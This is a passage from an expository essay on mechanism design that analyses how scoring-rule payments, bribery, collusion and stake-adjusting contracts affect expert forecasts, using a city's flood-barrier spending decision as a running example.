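The adaptive-payment rule is consistent with this. On the flat parts of the steep formula above, a misreport costs the adviser half as much as under the quadratic rule, so the adaptive-payment rule is worse by the first version's standard. But it protects the decision better, because the flat parts cover beliefs at which small misreports don't change the decision. The quadratic rule is the right choice if the city wants accurate probabilities for their own sake, or doesn't yet know how it will use them.

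The first version also gives a lower limit on manipulation for a single adviser. For the original flood formula, a stake of 0.001 and a budget of 5 million, the limit is about 249,000 dollars, almost the same as the 250,000 from the argument with 200 steps. The quadratic rule at full range allows 1 million. So with one adviser and a straight-line formula, no proper payment rule could reduce manipulation below about a quarter of what the quadratic rule allows.

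### A stronger incentive for the same money

The flood payments don't use the full range. They run from about 41,700 dollars, for an expert who says a flood is certain and is wrong, to 125,000 dollars, for one who says a flood is certain and is right. An expert who reports a zero chance of a flood gets 83,300 dollars even if one comes.

The city could instead pay each expert

125,000 × (1 − (r − o)²) dollars.

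This rule is still quadratic and its highest payment is still 125,000 dollars, but being completely wrong in either direction now earns nothing. A misreport of x now costs the expert 125,000 × x² dollars instead of about 41,700 × x². Because the incentive is three times as strong, the expert with a stake of 0.001 exaggerates by 0.02 instead of 0.06, and the manipulation falls from 300,000 dollars to 100,000.

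The city's expected cost hardly changes. An honest expert with a belief of 0.4 expects 95,000 dollars under the new formula and 90,000 under the old one. With a belief of 0.9, she expects 113,750 under the new formula and about 117,100 under the old one.

If the city is willing to risk its whole budget of 5 million, it can replace 125,000 with 250,000. The incentive is then six times as strong as in the original example, and the exaggeration falls to 0.01. More generally, a designer can strengthen the adaptive-payment rule by giving each outcome its own constant. This makes the incentive between four and six times as strong for any decision function that all the advisers influence, depending on where the function is steep. These changes don't affect how manipulation scales, which is the subject of the theorems, but a sixfold reduction would still matter to a city.

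### Raising the budget, flattening the decision and capping reports

The upper limit in Theorem 3 contains the quantities a city could try to change. (To keep the figures comparable, the examples below return to the original flood payments.)

Doubling the budget halves the manipulation, but whether this is worth the money depends on how many experts have stakes. If the city raises the budget from $5 million to $10 million, the expected payments to 20 honest experts with beliefs around 0.4 rise from about $1.8 million to $3.6 million. When all 20 have a stake of 0.001 in the same direction, the extra $1.8 million reduces the manipulation from $6 million to $3 million. When only one has such a stake, the manipulation falls from $300,000 to $150,000, a reduction worth much less than the extra payments.

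Even the first case is less clear than it looks, because when manipulation shifts spending by a dollar, the city does not necessarily lose a dollar. If it spends 76 million on barriers instead of 70 million, it gets larger barriers for the extra money. If 70 million was the point where another dollar spent on barriers would avoid exactly a dollar of damage, the first few dollars beyond it are nearly worth their cost. Payments to experts, by contrast, are a straightforward expense. The model measures how far the decision moves but not how much that costs the city.

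Flattening the decision is more powerful, because manipulation depends on the square of the slope, but a flatter formula also responds less to honest reports. Caps have the same drawback. Suppose the city counts any report below 0.3 as 0.3 and any report above 0.7 as 0.7, but otherwise keeps its formula. Each expert can then influence the decision only within a range of width 0.4, and the adaptive-payment rule can concentrate on that range. By the formula for ramps, this makes the incentive there 1.75 times as strong and reduces the exaggeration of an expert with a stake of 0.001 from 0.06 to about 0.034. But if all 20 experts sincerely believe 0.9, the city spends $100 million instead of $120 million.

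This 20 million doesn't count as manipulation if the capped formula is the target decision function, because the theorems define manipulation as the difference between the actual decision and whatever target the city has chosen. A city can therefore always lower the guaranteed limit on manipulation by choosing a target that depends less on its experts. Someone has to compare the reduction in manipulation with the loss of information, which requires knowing how often the experts will have extreme beliefs and be right.

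Caps are most useful for steep decisions with many advisers, where the adaptive-payment rule otherwise becomes the quadratic rule. If the city raises reports below 0.45 to 0.45 and lowers reports above 0.55 to 0.55 before taking the mean, an expert who reports 0.1 can't affect the decision by changing her report slightly, whatever her colleagues report. Each of the 20 experts can affect it with a small change only if her own report is between 0.45 and 0.55, and in that range the adaptive-payment rule is again 5.5 times as strong as the quadratic rule. The decision becomes close to a vote, in which most experts count as either for or against the barriers and only undecided ones count as somewhere in between.

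### Adding advisers

The number of advisers, m, is in the denominator of the upper limit. Wüthrich and colleagues find this particularly interesting because it suggests that a city could reduce manipulation by adding advisers, without spending more. This is true only if the total stake stays the same.

Under the city's formula, an expert with a stake of 0.001 exaggerates by 0.06 however many colleagues she has. The overall effect therefore depends on how many colleagues have stakes of their own:

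| Number of experts | Only one has a stake of 0.001 | All have a stake of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 20 | $300,000 | $6 million |
| 100 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $6 million |

Adding colleagues dilutes the exaggeration of the one expert with shares only if the colleagues are disinterested. If they also own shares, manipulation doesn't fall, because the total stake grows in proportion to the number of advisers and cancels the m in the denominator. In general, manipulation under this formula is 6 million dollars for every 0.001 of *average* stake, whether the average is taken over 20 people or 1,000, provided that no expert's belief is too close to 0 or 1 for her to misreport as much as she would like.

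In some cases, the advisers' total stake could plausibly stay fixed as the panel grows. If the only interest at issue is the building firm's profit of five cents per dollar, the shareholders' stakes can't add up to more than 0.05, however many of them advise the city. But people who know about flood barriers tend to work for firms that build them, so a city that doubles its panel may well double the number of members with such jobs. Consulting more copies of one AI model would similarly add whatever bias the first copy had.

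The city could also keep the budget at 250,000 dollars per expert as the panel grows. With 100 experts who each have a stake of 0.001, this would reduce the manipulation from 6 million dollars to 1.2 million, but require a total budget of 25 million.

A cheaper approach is to choose advisers whose interests conflict, since equal and opposite stakes cancel under the city's formula. This works less well when beliefs are close to 0 or 1. Suppose ten experts have a stake of 0.001 and ten have −0.001, and all 20 believe the probability of a flood is 0.02. Those who want large barriers report 0.08. Those who want small barriers would like to report −0.04 but can't go below zero, so the mean is 0.04 and the city overspends by 2 million dollars. The city also has to know which side each expert is on and roughly how large their stake is, which is more than it knows in the model.

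### Paying for work as well as honesty

In the model, an adviser already has a belief and only has to decide whether to report it. Real advisers have to do some work first, and accuracy payments give them little reason to do it. Suppose a flood expert starts with a belief of 0.4, and a month of modelling would change it to either 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. Under the original flood payments, doing the modelling would raise her expected pay by about 417 dollars. The city is paying her around 90,000 dollars, but she would get nearly all of it without the modelling, so she will not spend a month on it.

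The full-range version of the quadratic rule raises the reward for the month's work to 2,500 dollars. If the city spreads the same budget over 100 experts, the reward falls to 500 dollars, and with 1,000 experts it falls to 50 dollars. A large panel may be honest and well balanced but still know very little, because none of its members had a reason to find out more.

The adaptive-payment rule at least encourages research where the city most needs it. When the expert's belief is on the ramp from 0.45 to 0.55, research that might change her mind is worth 5.5 times as much to her as under the quadratic rule. Far from the ramp, it is worth half as much as under the quadratic rule.

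The payments also have to be large enough to persuade people to take part. Wüthrich and colleagues note that adding advisers works only while each one still earns enough to participate, and they report that ten advisers were enough in their lending simulation. Their model leaves out how low pay can change who takes part. An expert who owns shares in the building firm may be willing to advise the city for nothing, because she wants to influence the decision. If the pay is too low, the disinterested experts leave first and the average stake goes up. A guaranteed fee would help keep them, but it comes out of the same budget as the accuracy payments, so a generous fee would leave the city unable to use the full range of those payments.

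Paying experts only for their probabilities can't reward some of their most useful work, such as explaining what a forecast is based on. If ten of the 20 experts rely on the same hydrological study, the mean of their reports counts that study ten times, and the city can't tell this from the probabilities alone. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pay for written explanations, which would reveal the overlap. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, who states an updated forecast after each report. Each expert is paid according to how much her report improves the supervisor's forecast, and the supervisor is paid for accuracy.

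This alone doesn't produce explanations, since the supervisor would respond just as much to a bare number, which takes no time to write. The supervisor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues show that, with this commitment, there is an equilibrium in which the experts give their true beliefs and their reasons. The commitment is hard to keep because a number without reasons still contains information, and the supervisor would be better off using it once it has arrived.

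The experts in this scheme have no stake in the decision. An expert who did would have a reason to write a persuasive explanation for an exaggerated number, though other people could check the written argument. The scheme is also hard to run on the city's budget, because a reward for improving the forecast can be negative and the city can't fine its experts. This happens when an honest report moves the forecast in the wrong direction, for example when an expert has good reasons to expect a flood that then doesn't happen.

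### Deposits and future influence

The city could fine its experts if it asked them for a deposit first. Suppose each of the 20 experts deposits 250,000 dollars and the city later pays her

500,000 × (1 − (r − o)²) dollars,

which includes the return of her deposit. After subtracting the deposit, she ends up with somewhere between a loss of 250,000 and a gain of 250,000. The city never pays out more than its 5 million on balance, but the incentive is twice as strong as the strongest one it could offer without deposits. The expert with a stake of 0.001 now exaggerates by only 0.005.

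The drawback is that honest experts can lose a lot of money. An expert who puts the probability at 0.9 has, by her own estimate, a one in ten chance of losing 155,000 dollars. In the model she doesn't mind, because her expected gain is 205,000 dollars. A real hydrologist probably would mind, and might not have 250,000 dollars to deposit. People with a large stake in the barriers would be more willing to accept the risk, so deposits could make the panel less impartial.

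Influence over later decisions can also substitute for cash. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) studies experts who forecast a long series of events and want their forecasts chosen as often as possible. The simplest scheme, choosing the expert with the best record so far, gives an expert who has fallen behind a reason to gamble on an extreme forecast, because a moderate one would certainly leave her behind.

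Their solution is to choose the forecaster by lottery. Before each new round, the mechanism goes through all the past rounds. For each one, it picks an expert at random and gives her a penalty point with a probability between one half and three quarters, depending on how bad her forecast was. The expert with the fewest points makes the next forecast. An honest forecast gives her the lowest probability of a point from that round, so she has no reason to gamble. This holds whichever future rounds she cares about, as long as she believes the rounds are independent.

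Komiyama and colleagues also show that the mechanism learns which experts to rely on. With N experts and T rounds, its total loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most an amount that grows like √(TN) × log T, so the average excess per round shrinks over time. In a second version, only the chosen expert has to make a forecast, so the others needn't do any research that round. This version learns more slowly, with an excess that grows like T^(2/3) × N^(1/3) × log T.

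A city that decides once about flood barriers can't use this method. With 20 experts, the guarantee means nothing until there have been well over 20 rounds, and each round of a five-year flood forecast takes five years. The method would suit a lender who decides about new borrowers every week and soon finds out who has repaid.

The experts in this model want to be chosen but don't care what decision follows. For advisers who do care, future influence has an advantage over cash as a reward because it is worth most to those with the largest stakes. But they value it most because they can use it to sway decisions. An expert who wants large barriers could give honest rainfall forecasts for years, become the city's most trusted adviser, and then exaggerate when the city decides whether to build them.

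## When a budget can deter bribery

So far the advisers' stakes have come from their own shares or land, and no budget could make every adviser honest. If the stake comes from a bribe, somebody has to pay it, and the city can try to make the bribe cost more than it earns the briber.

The expert whose shares give her a stake of a tenth of a cent per dollar raises her report from 0.40 to 0.46, which increases spending by $300,000. A building firm could give an expert without shares the same incentive by promising her a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. If all 20 experts believe 0.40, the bribe raises spending from $70 million to $70.3 million. The firm makes five cents of profit on each dollar, so it earns an extra $15,000 but owes the expert $70,300. A smaller bribe doesn't help, because the gain and the cost shrink together. A bribe a tenth as large earns the firm $1,500 and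 costs it about $7,000.

When a bribe is small, the briber's gain and cost are both proportional to its size, and the budget determines which is larger. An adviser with her own stake in the decision, by contrast, always gains from a small enough lie.

### The bribery game

Wüthrich, York and Parkes add one participant to their model, the *briber*, a third party who gains from the decision and pays advisers to move it. The briber earns v for each unit of the decision (0.05 for the building firm) and can reach some of the advisers but perhaps not all. The game then runs as follows:

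1. The city announces its decision rule and payment rule.
2. The briber promises each adviser it can reach a share c of the decision.
3. Each adviser sees her own offer, but not her colleagues' offers, and sends in her report.
4. The city acts on the reports, and later pays the advisers for accuracy.
5. The briber pays each bribed adviser her share c multiplied by the whole decision.

If C is the sum of the promised shares, the briber ends up with (v − C) times the decision. The briber always keeps its promises and faces no penalty for bribery.

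The negative result uses *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* because the briber moves first. In this equilibrium, each adviser responds as well as she can to any offer she might receive, including unexpected ones, and the briber chooses its offers with those responses in mind. This rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats, such as an adviser's threat to misreport against her own interests to deter the briber.

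### How large the budget has to be

Theorem 5 gives a budget that is large enough under the adaptive-payment rule. The proof starts from the earlier limit on manipulation, in which total stakes of C move the decision by at most 6 × (C/β) × (differentiable sensitivity). The briber earns less than v on each unit of that movement. It also pays at least C times the smallest value the decision can take, since it owes a share of the whole decision. C appears in both amounts and cancels, so no bribe is profitable if

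β ≥ 6 × v × (differentiable sensitivity) / (smallest value of f).

In that case every rationalizable report is truthful, and the city makes the same decision it would have made if it had known the advisers' beliefs.

For the flood formula, the differentiable sensitivity is 10,000/n and the smallest value is 30, so the sufficient budget is 100/n million dollars. This is $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100. The city's $5 million budget is just enough for its 20 experts.

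In this linear case we can also find the exact threshold. An expert with a promised share c exaggerates by 300c/β, and each unit of exaggeration adds 100/n million to the spending. If honest reports would lead to spending of A million, bribes with a total share of C raise it to

A + 30,000 × C / (βn).

With β = 5 and n = 20 this is A + 300C, and the firm's profit is (0.05 − C) × (A + 300C). The derivative at C = 0 is 15 − A. It is negative, because A is at least 30, and larger bribes only make it more negative. In general the firm stays away if

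β ≥ 1,500 / (A × n).

The temptation is greatest when A = 30, where all the experts are sure there will be no flood. The required budget is then $50/n million, or $2.5 million for 20 experts. This is half the budget given by Theorem 5, because the theorem's proof includes the same cautious allowance that doubled the earlier limit on manipulation. The full-range quadratic payments, which are six times as strong for the same budget, would reduce the required budget to about $417,000.

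If the budget is too small, the bribes can be large. With a $1 million budget, the original payments and beliefs of zero, the firm would promise the experts a total of 1.5 cents per dollar the city spends. Each expert would report 0.225, and the city would spend $52.5 million instead of $30 million. The firm would still gain $337,500 after paying $787,500 in bribes.

Theorem 4 covers every possible mechanism. It says that for some beliefs the decision will miss its target in every equilibrium if

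β ≤ v × sensitivity / (16 × largest value of f).

The proof needs a briber who can reach only one adviser. For the flood formula, with a sensitivity of about 122 and a maximum of 130, the condition rules out budgets up to about $2,900. The two theorems agree on how the required budget changes with the slope and, apart from a logarithm, with the number of advisers. But they leave a wide gap in dollars, and we don't know whether some cleverer payment rule could deter the firm with, say, $50,000. (When the authors restate the necessary condition for bounded-linear functions, they print its inequality the wrong way round.)

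To use these results, the city needs an upper limit on the briber's profit per dollar. This is easier to find than each expert's private interests, since company accounts give a rough idea of construction margins. The exact threshold is proportional to the margin, so with 20 experts a budget of $5 million deters a firm that earns up to ten cents on the dollar.

Yes-or-no decisions remain a problem whatever the budget, because an expert whose belief is close enough to the threshold loses almost nothing by reporting a belief on the other side. The firm would earn $5 million from a $100 million barrier, so it could easily cover that loss with a bribe.

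### Bribes on extra spending only

The firm is deterred because it has to pay the experts a share of money the city would have spent anyway. In the example with beliefs of 0.40, nearly all of the $70,300 bribe is a payment for the first $70 million. A sensible firm would try to avoid this payment.

The city announces its formula, so everybody knows that it will spend at least $30 million. The firm could promise each expert a share only of the spending above that amount. Her incentive to exaggerate is the same as before, because another dollar of spending still earns her the same bribe. If the experts' mean belief is q, the firm's net gain from bribing, in millions of dollars, is now

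15C − 100qC − 300C².

For small C this is positive whenever q is below 0.15. If all the experts' true beliefs are zero, the firm does best by promising them 2.5 cents per dollar in total. Each expert then reports 0.075, and the city spends an extra $7.5 million. The firm earns $375,000 on that spending and pays half of it in bribes.

Doubling the budget to $10 million lowers the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.075, but no budget lowers it to zero. The formula in Theorem 5 has the decision's smallest value in its denominator, and a bribe on spending above the floor effectively makes that value zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee honesty, whatever the budget, for a decision whose minimum really is zero, such as a grant that the city may refuse altogether.

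The firm can do better still if it has a good idea of what honest experts would say, because it could then pay only for spending above that figure. This is profitable at any belief that leaves room to exaggerate, and it again adds $7.5 million to the spending. The bribes then have the same effect as if the experts owned stakes totalling 0.025. A larger budget reduces the manipulation in proportion but never eliminates it, just as with advisers who have interests of their own.

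A percentage of the contract value is a plausible kickback, but nothing in the model explains why a briber who can make binding promises would choose such an expensive one. I think this considerably weakens the paper's positive result.

### Paying for the report itself

A briber who can check what an expert reported can spend even less by offering her a fixed sum for reporting 1. If she believes a flood is impossible, reporting 1 lowers her expected pay by β/6n, or about $41,700. The firm can therefore buy all 20 reports for a little over $833,000. This raises spending from $30 million to $130 million and increases the firm's profit from the barriers by $5 million.

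With 20 experts who all believe zero and a budget of $5 million, the firm's best offers of each kind give:

| Form of bribe | Extra spending | Bribes paid | Firm's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all spending | none | none | none |
| Share of spending above $30 million | $7.5 million | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Fixed sum for reporting 1 | $100 million | $833,000 | $4.17 million |

Bribing experts with a share of the spending is expensive because each expert receives a share of the whole increase, although she causes only a twentieth of it. In the second row, each expert gives up about $234 of expected accuracy pay and receives $9,375 from the firm. If the firm offers a fixed sum instead, it only has to replace the accuracy pay she loses.

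The firm doesn't need to know the experts' beliefs to do this, because $41,700 is enough to get any of them to report 1. Experts with higher beliefs lose less by doing so. If they all believe 0.4, the firm still spends $833,000 and gains $3 million. A sponsor who pays for a favourable mention in an AI system's answers can check the answer in the same way.

Adding experts doesn't protect the city. If it divides the same budget among 100 experts, each report costs the firm a fifth as much and moves the decision a fifth as far, so the firm still pays $833,000 in total. Using the full range of payments helps by raising the cost of the reports to $5 million, which is exactly what they are worth to the firm. But the firm can instead pay the experts to report 0.5, which costs it $1.25 million and earns it $2.5 million. It can always profit from a small enough misreport.

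The law may therefore matter more than the size of the payments. Under the original payments, the firm makes about $208,000 on each expert it bribes to report 1. If each expert had a one in ten chance of going to the police, a conviction that cost the firm more than about $2.1 million would deter it. With 100 experts, the profit per expert falls to about $41,700, and a fine of about $417,000 would be enough at the same odds. Adding experts therefore helps when each approach is risky, even if their accuracy pay does little to stop the bribe.

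### Bribes that depend on the other advisers

A briber can also make an offer depend on what everybody else does. Dal Bó (2004) studies such offers to voting committees in *Bribing Voters*. Suppose a developer wants to buy a green area owned by three neighbours. They all dislike the plan, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green area if her vote is decisive.

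If her vote isn't decisive, she can't change the result and may as well take the penny. If it is decisive, the developer compensates her. She therefore votes yes whatever she expects the others to do. All three reason this way, so the vote is unanimous. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer gets the land for three pennies. The scheme works for committees of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity.

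Accuracy pay hinders this trick because an expert who misreports loses the pay even if her report doesn't change the decision. Dal Bó considers a similar loss for legislators whose constituents punish them for voting for a bad bill, whether or not it passes. With three legislators, the briber then has to pay either three times the loss from the vote itself or twice the sum of that loss and a legislator's loss from the decision, whichever is smaller. If each legislator loses 10 from the vote itself and 50 from the decision, the briber pays 30, which compensates them for their votes but not for the decision.

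Under the city's original formula, conditional offers don't save the builder anything. Each report moves spending by the same amount whatever the others say, so no expert can assume that her report makes no difference. If she owns land that the barriers would spoil, the builder has to compensate her for the part of the damage that her report causes.

This changes when the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the city spends $130 million if the mean report reaches 0.5 and $30 million otherwise. All 20 experts believe a flood is impossible, and each owns land that would lose $200,000 in value if the city spent the larger sum. Compensating all of them for their land would cost the builder $4 million. Instead, the builder asks each expert to report 0.53, replaces the roughly $11,700 of accuracy pay she loses by doing so, and promises her the $200,000 only if her report changes the decision.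 If one expert reports zero instead, the mean is still just above 0.5, so no single report changes the decision and the builder never owes the $200,000. The builder pays about $234,000 altogether. Without the accuracy payments, the bribes would have cost a few pennies, but $234,000 is still much less than the $5 million that the city's extra spending is worth to the builder.

A briber can get a similar effect by persuading people that their colleagues are already bought, since someone who thinks her vote can't change the outcome will sell it for less. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

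### Keeping the reports secret

Paying a fixed bribe for a false report works only if the briber can see the report. If the city keeps the reports secret, the builder has to base its bribes on the spending, which is public. In the table above, secrecy would reduce the builder's gain from $4.17 million to $187,500. Secrecy therefore seems to help the city far more than a moderate increase in its budget would.

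Keeping reports secret is hard because the accuracy payment reveals what the expert reported. Under the city's payment rule, an expert who receives $41,700 after five years without a flood must have reported 1, and one who receives $83,300 must have reported 0. She can prove her report to the builder by showing her bank statement. If the city lets experts revise their reports in private until the deadline, a copy of a report no longer proves what the final version said, but the payment still reveals it.

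It could hide more by paying through a lottery. Each expert gets either $125,000 or nothing, with a probability that gives her the same expected payment as before. If there is no flood, an expert who reported 0 wins with probability 2/3 and one who reported 1 wins with probability 1/3, so the result is only weak evidence of what she reported. The builder can still offer a bribe to anyone who shows that she lost. The bribe has to be slightly more than $125,000 to make reporting 1 worthwhile for an expert whose honest report would be 0. She would collect it two times out of three, so the 20 reports now cost the builder about $1.67 million on average, which is twice as much as without the lottery but still leaves the scheme profitable.

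Even with perfect secrecy, the spending reveals information about the reports. Under the city's formula, it reaches $130 million only if all 20 experts report 1. The builder could therefore promise each expert $50,000 if spending reaches $130 million, and nothing otherwise. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024), which studies bribes to participants in cryptocurrency systems, uses the term "effective" for bribes like this, which are paid only if the attack succeeds, and "guided" for bribes that pay for the act itself, whether or not the attack succeeds.

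The effective bribe costs the builder $1 million and can succeed, but the experts have to trust each other a lot. If one of them reports honestly, the others lose accuracy pay and receive no bribe. An expert who believes zero will take part only if she thinks the chance that all 19 colleagues take part is above 83%. If she judges them one by one, she has to be about 99% sure of each. Even if the builder offered each expert $250,000, which would use up its entire gain, she would have to be about 91% sure of each colleague.

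Limited access to the experts does little to deter a builder who offers bribes that promise a share of the spending. A total share of 0.001 moves spending by $300,000 whether one expert receives all of it or 20 split it equally, so having fewer experts to bribe restricts only how far the builder can move spending. Limited access matters more for an all-or-nothing bribe, because the builder must judge from the spending alone whether the bribe worked. If the builder can't reach one of the experts and can't guess her report, her honest answer may move spending by up to $5 million. A bribed expert who gets scared and reports honestly moves it by up to the same amount, so the builder often can't tell whether anyone it bribed has cheated it.

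Dal Bó finds that secret voting in legislatures prevents constituents from punishing members who voted for a bad bill. He recommends secrecy where members care a lot about the decision itself and little about being held to account for their votes. The city can avoid much of this conflict between secrecy and accountability because it can score every report without publishing any of them. But keeping the reports secret also prevents outsiders from noticing that an expert's forecasts always favour the builders. Secrecy can even make matters worse if a spy in the city's office shows the builder the unpublished reports.

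### More than one briber

The model has a single briber who wants a larger decision, but in practice several building firms might share the work. If four firms each expect a quarter of it, each earns 1.25 cents per dollar that the city spends. When bribes are paid on the whole decision, the budget needed to deter any one firm falls from $2.5 million to $625,000, because a firm that bribes an expert pays the full cost and leaves three quarters of the benefit to its rivals. If bribes are paid only on spending above $30 million and beliefs are zero, the four firms together add $3 million to the spending, compared with $7.5 million for a single firm. The city loses this advantage if the firms form a cartel.

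The landowners might also bribe the experts to report less. Suppose they gain five cents for every dollar the city doesn't spend, and promise the experts a share of the amount by which spending falls short of $130 million. By the same calculation as for the builder, this bribe is profitable only if the mean belief is above 0.85. For mean beliefs between 0.15 and 0.85, neither the builder nor the landowners can profit from a bribe of this form.

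If both sides can check the reports, they can bid against each other for each expert. In Dal Bó's voting model, this competition stops a briber from capturing a committee at no cost. But he also shows that cheap capture can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little. A city that relies on the landowners to keep the builders in check needs both groups to be organized and each to know that the other is approaching the experts.

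### Advisers who pool their pay

A group of advisers can also move the decision at the city's expense without outside money. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that, in various cases, advisers who disagree about a forecast can increase their combined pay by coordinating their reports, even if the payment rule is strictly proper. This is usually called *arbitrage* because the group gains whatever the outcome.

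*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates it with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If three of the city's experts held these beliefs about the flood and all reported their average of 60%, the city would pay them about $5,800 more in total than if they had reported honestly, whether or not it flooded. This would cost the city money but wouldn't change the spending set by its formula, because the mean report would stay the same.

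But a builder could use the surplus to manipulate the city's decision. If the three experts all report 0.637 instead, their combined pay is no lower than with honest reports, whether or not it floods. The city then spends about $560,000 too much, and the builder makes about $28,000. The builder doesn't have to pay any bribes, but the experts need to share their pay, because if there is no flood, the one who believed a flood was 90% likely gains while the others lose.

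This is possible because the city pays each expert separately. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents strictly proper payment rules that prevent experts from guaranteeing themselves a gain by colluding. The rules do this by making each expert's pay also depend on the others' reports. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents rules that also prevent collusion in which each member only expects to gain, given her own belief. Such rules would stop the three experts from financing the exaggeration out of the city's payments, but the builder could still finance it with its own money.

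## Contracts that account for the adviser's stake

The payment rules so far are meant to outweigh an adviser's stake when the city doesn't know how large it is. If the city does know, it can subtract the stake from her pay, so she gains nothing by moving the decision.

### Subtracting a known stake

In the earlier example, a city has a single flood expert and builds a barrier only if she reports a probability of at least 0.8. If the barrier is worth 10,000 dollars to her, the quadratic rule doesn't stop her from misreporting when her belief is between about 0.69 and 0.8.

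Now suppose the city subtracts 10,000 dollars from her pay whenever it builds. If she believes the probability is 0.79, reporting 0.80 still gets the barrier built, but the deduction cancels what the barrier is worth to her. She would also lose 83 dollars of expected accuracy pay, so she reports 0.79.

Craig Boutilier sets out the general version in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. His *compensation rule* is

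payment = proper score − value to the adviser of the decision taken.

Her payment plus what the decision is worth to her equals a proper score, so she does best by telling the truth. Boutilier also proves that any payment rule that makes her truthful must have this property.

The value can depend on the outcome as well as the decision. In the published version's example, a chief strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product but loses some if the product fails, so the officer has to subtract a different amount in each case. He doesn't have to reveal his decision rule beforehand, only promise to subtract the value of whatever he decides.

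In the city's formula for 20 experts, the deduction is small. A report of r adds 5r million dollars to the spending, which is worth 5,000 × r dollars to an expert with a stake of 0.001. Subtracting that amount from her pay eliminates her 300,000 dollars of manipulation and saves the city a little money.

The expert must also be willing to take part. If she thinks the city will build the barrier without her advice, she will refuse any contract that leaves her with less than 10,000 dollars. The cheapest rule that always satisfies her pays 10,000 dollars if the city doesn't build and nothing if it does. She then ends up with 10,000 dollars either way, and adding a small payment for accuracy gives her a reason to be honest. The city can therefore ensure complete honesty for little more than the value of her stake if it knows that value, but no budget is large enough if it doesn't.

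### When the city knows the stake only roughly

Boutilier argues that a strategy officer will almost always have some idea of what a division head stands to gain. Suppose the city knows that the barrier is worth between 8,000 and 12,000 dollars to the expert, and subtracts 10,000. If the true figure is 12,000, she still gains 2,000 dollars from the barrier and misreports when her belief is between about 0.751 and 0.8. Without the deduction, the range would start at 0.68. (If the true figure is 8,000, she is tempted to prevent the barrier when her belief is just above 0.8.)

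Boutilier's general bounds work in the same way. Suppose the city knows what each decision is worth to her to within an interval of width u, and always subtracts the midpoint. She can then gain at most u by misreporting. If her expected score has a curvature of at least κ, a misreport of x costs her at least κx²/2, so she never misreports by more than

√(2u/κ).

In the example, u is 4,000 dollars and κ is a third of the budget, so the bound is 0.069. The actual figure is 0.049 because the city knows for certain that not building is worth nothing to her. Since the bound depends on the square root of the uncertainty about the stake, halving that uncertainty reduces the bound by only about 30%.

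Boutilier also measures how much the principal loses from the misreport, which the budget model leaves out. Suppose a barrier costs 100 million dollars and would prevent 125 million of damage in a flood, so it is worth building only if the probability of a flood is at least 0.8. If the city builds it when the probability is 0.751, the expected benefit is 93.9 million and the expected loss is 6.1 million. The budget model would count this as 100 million dollars of manipulation, the same amount as if the probability were zero.

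Since only misreports that cross the threshold do any harm, Boutilier recommends making the penalties strongest there. Wüthrich and colleagues' adaptive-payment rule uses the same idea. With one threshold, the city can go further and put nearly all the money into a single bet. It pays the expert 4 million dollars for any report below 0.8. For a higher report, it pays 5 million if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't. An expert with belief q who crosses the threshold from below loses 5 million × (0.8 − q) in expected pay. If the barrier is worth 12,000 dollars to her, the city's largest expected loss from a misreport is:

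| | Quadratic rule | Single bet at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No allowance for the stake | $15 million | $300,000 |
| Allowance of $10,000 | $6.1 million | $50,000 |

In this example, putting the bet in the right place helps more than knowing the adviser's stake. But the single bet rewards all reports below 0.8 equally, so the city would have to add a small quadratic payment to learn the probability itself.

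One set of Boutilier's bounds needs a correction because it assumes a score that cannot exist, under which misreporting by x lowers the adviser's expected payment by at least a fixed multiple of x, whatever the adviser believes. By the formula for the two losses, the gap between the flood and no-flood payments would then rise by a fixed amount over every step in the report, however small, and so without limit. A score can have this property at a single threshold, as the single bet does, and his later theorem about decision boundaries needs only that.

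### Why a contract that asks only for the belief must ignore it

The city could ask the expert what the barrier is worth to her, but if it subtracts whatever she says, she will say zero. In *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) studies what a contract can achieve when only the adviser knows her stake. The setting has one adviser, a yes-or-no decision, and payments of any size to or from the adviser.

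His first theorem is about contracts under which the adviser reports only a belief. Suppose the adviser could have either of two different stakes and, with either one, could hold any belief. If the contract makes truthful reporting optimal in every case, the probability that the principal acts must be the same whatever the adviser reports.

To see why, let x(q) be the probability that the city builds after a report of q, and let *gap(q)* again be the adviser's payment if the flood comes minus her payment if it doesn't. Suppose one adviser values the barrier at L dollars and another values it at H. Let U_L(q) and U_H(q) be their expected totals when they truthfully report q.

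1. Suppose an expert with belief z reports q instead. She gets the same chance of a barrier and the same payments as an honest expert with belief q, but she thinks the flood has probability z. Her expected total is therefore U(q) + gap(q) × (z − q). For honesty to be optimal, U(z) must be at least this large.
2. So if we plot U against belief, the curve never falls below a straight line that touches it at q and has slope *gap(q)*. This holds at every q, which makes the curve convex. A convex curve has a definite slope almost everywhere, and here that slope must be *gap(q)*.
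3. Both experts face the same payments, so U_L and U_H have the same slope almost everywhere. Two convex curves with this property differ by a constant.
4. At any given belief, the experts' totals differ only in what the barrier is worth to them, so U_H(q) − U_L(q) = (H − L) × x(q). Since the left side is constant, x(q) is constant too.

In Cowgill's theorem, the difference between H and L can be a single dollar, and even unlimited money doesn't help. Theorem 1 in the budget model, by contrast, describes the manipulation that remains for a given budget. But Cowgill's theorem requires exact honesty from everybody. The single bet at 0.8 doesn't meet that requirement, although it gives the right decision for nearly all beliefs.

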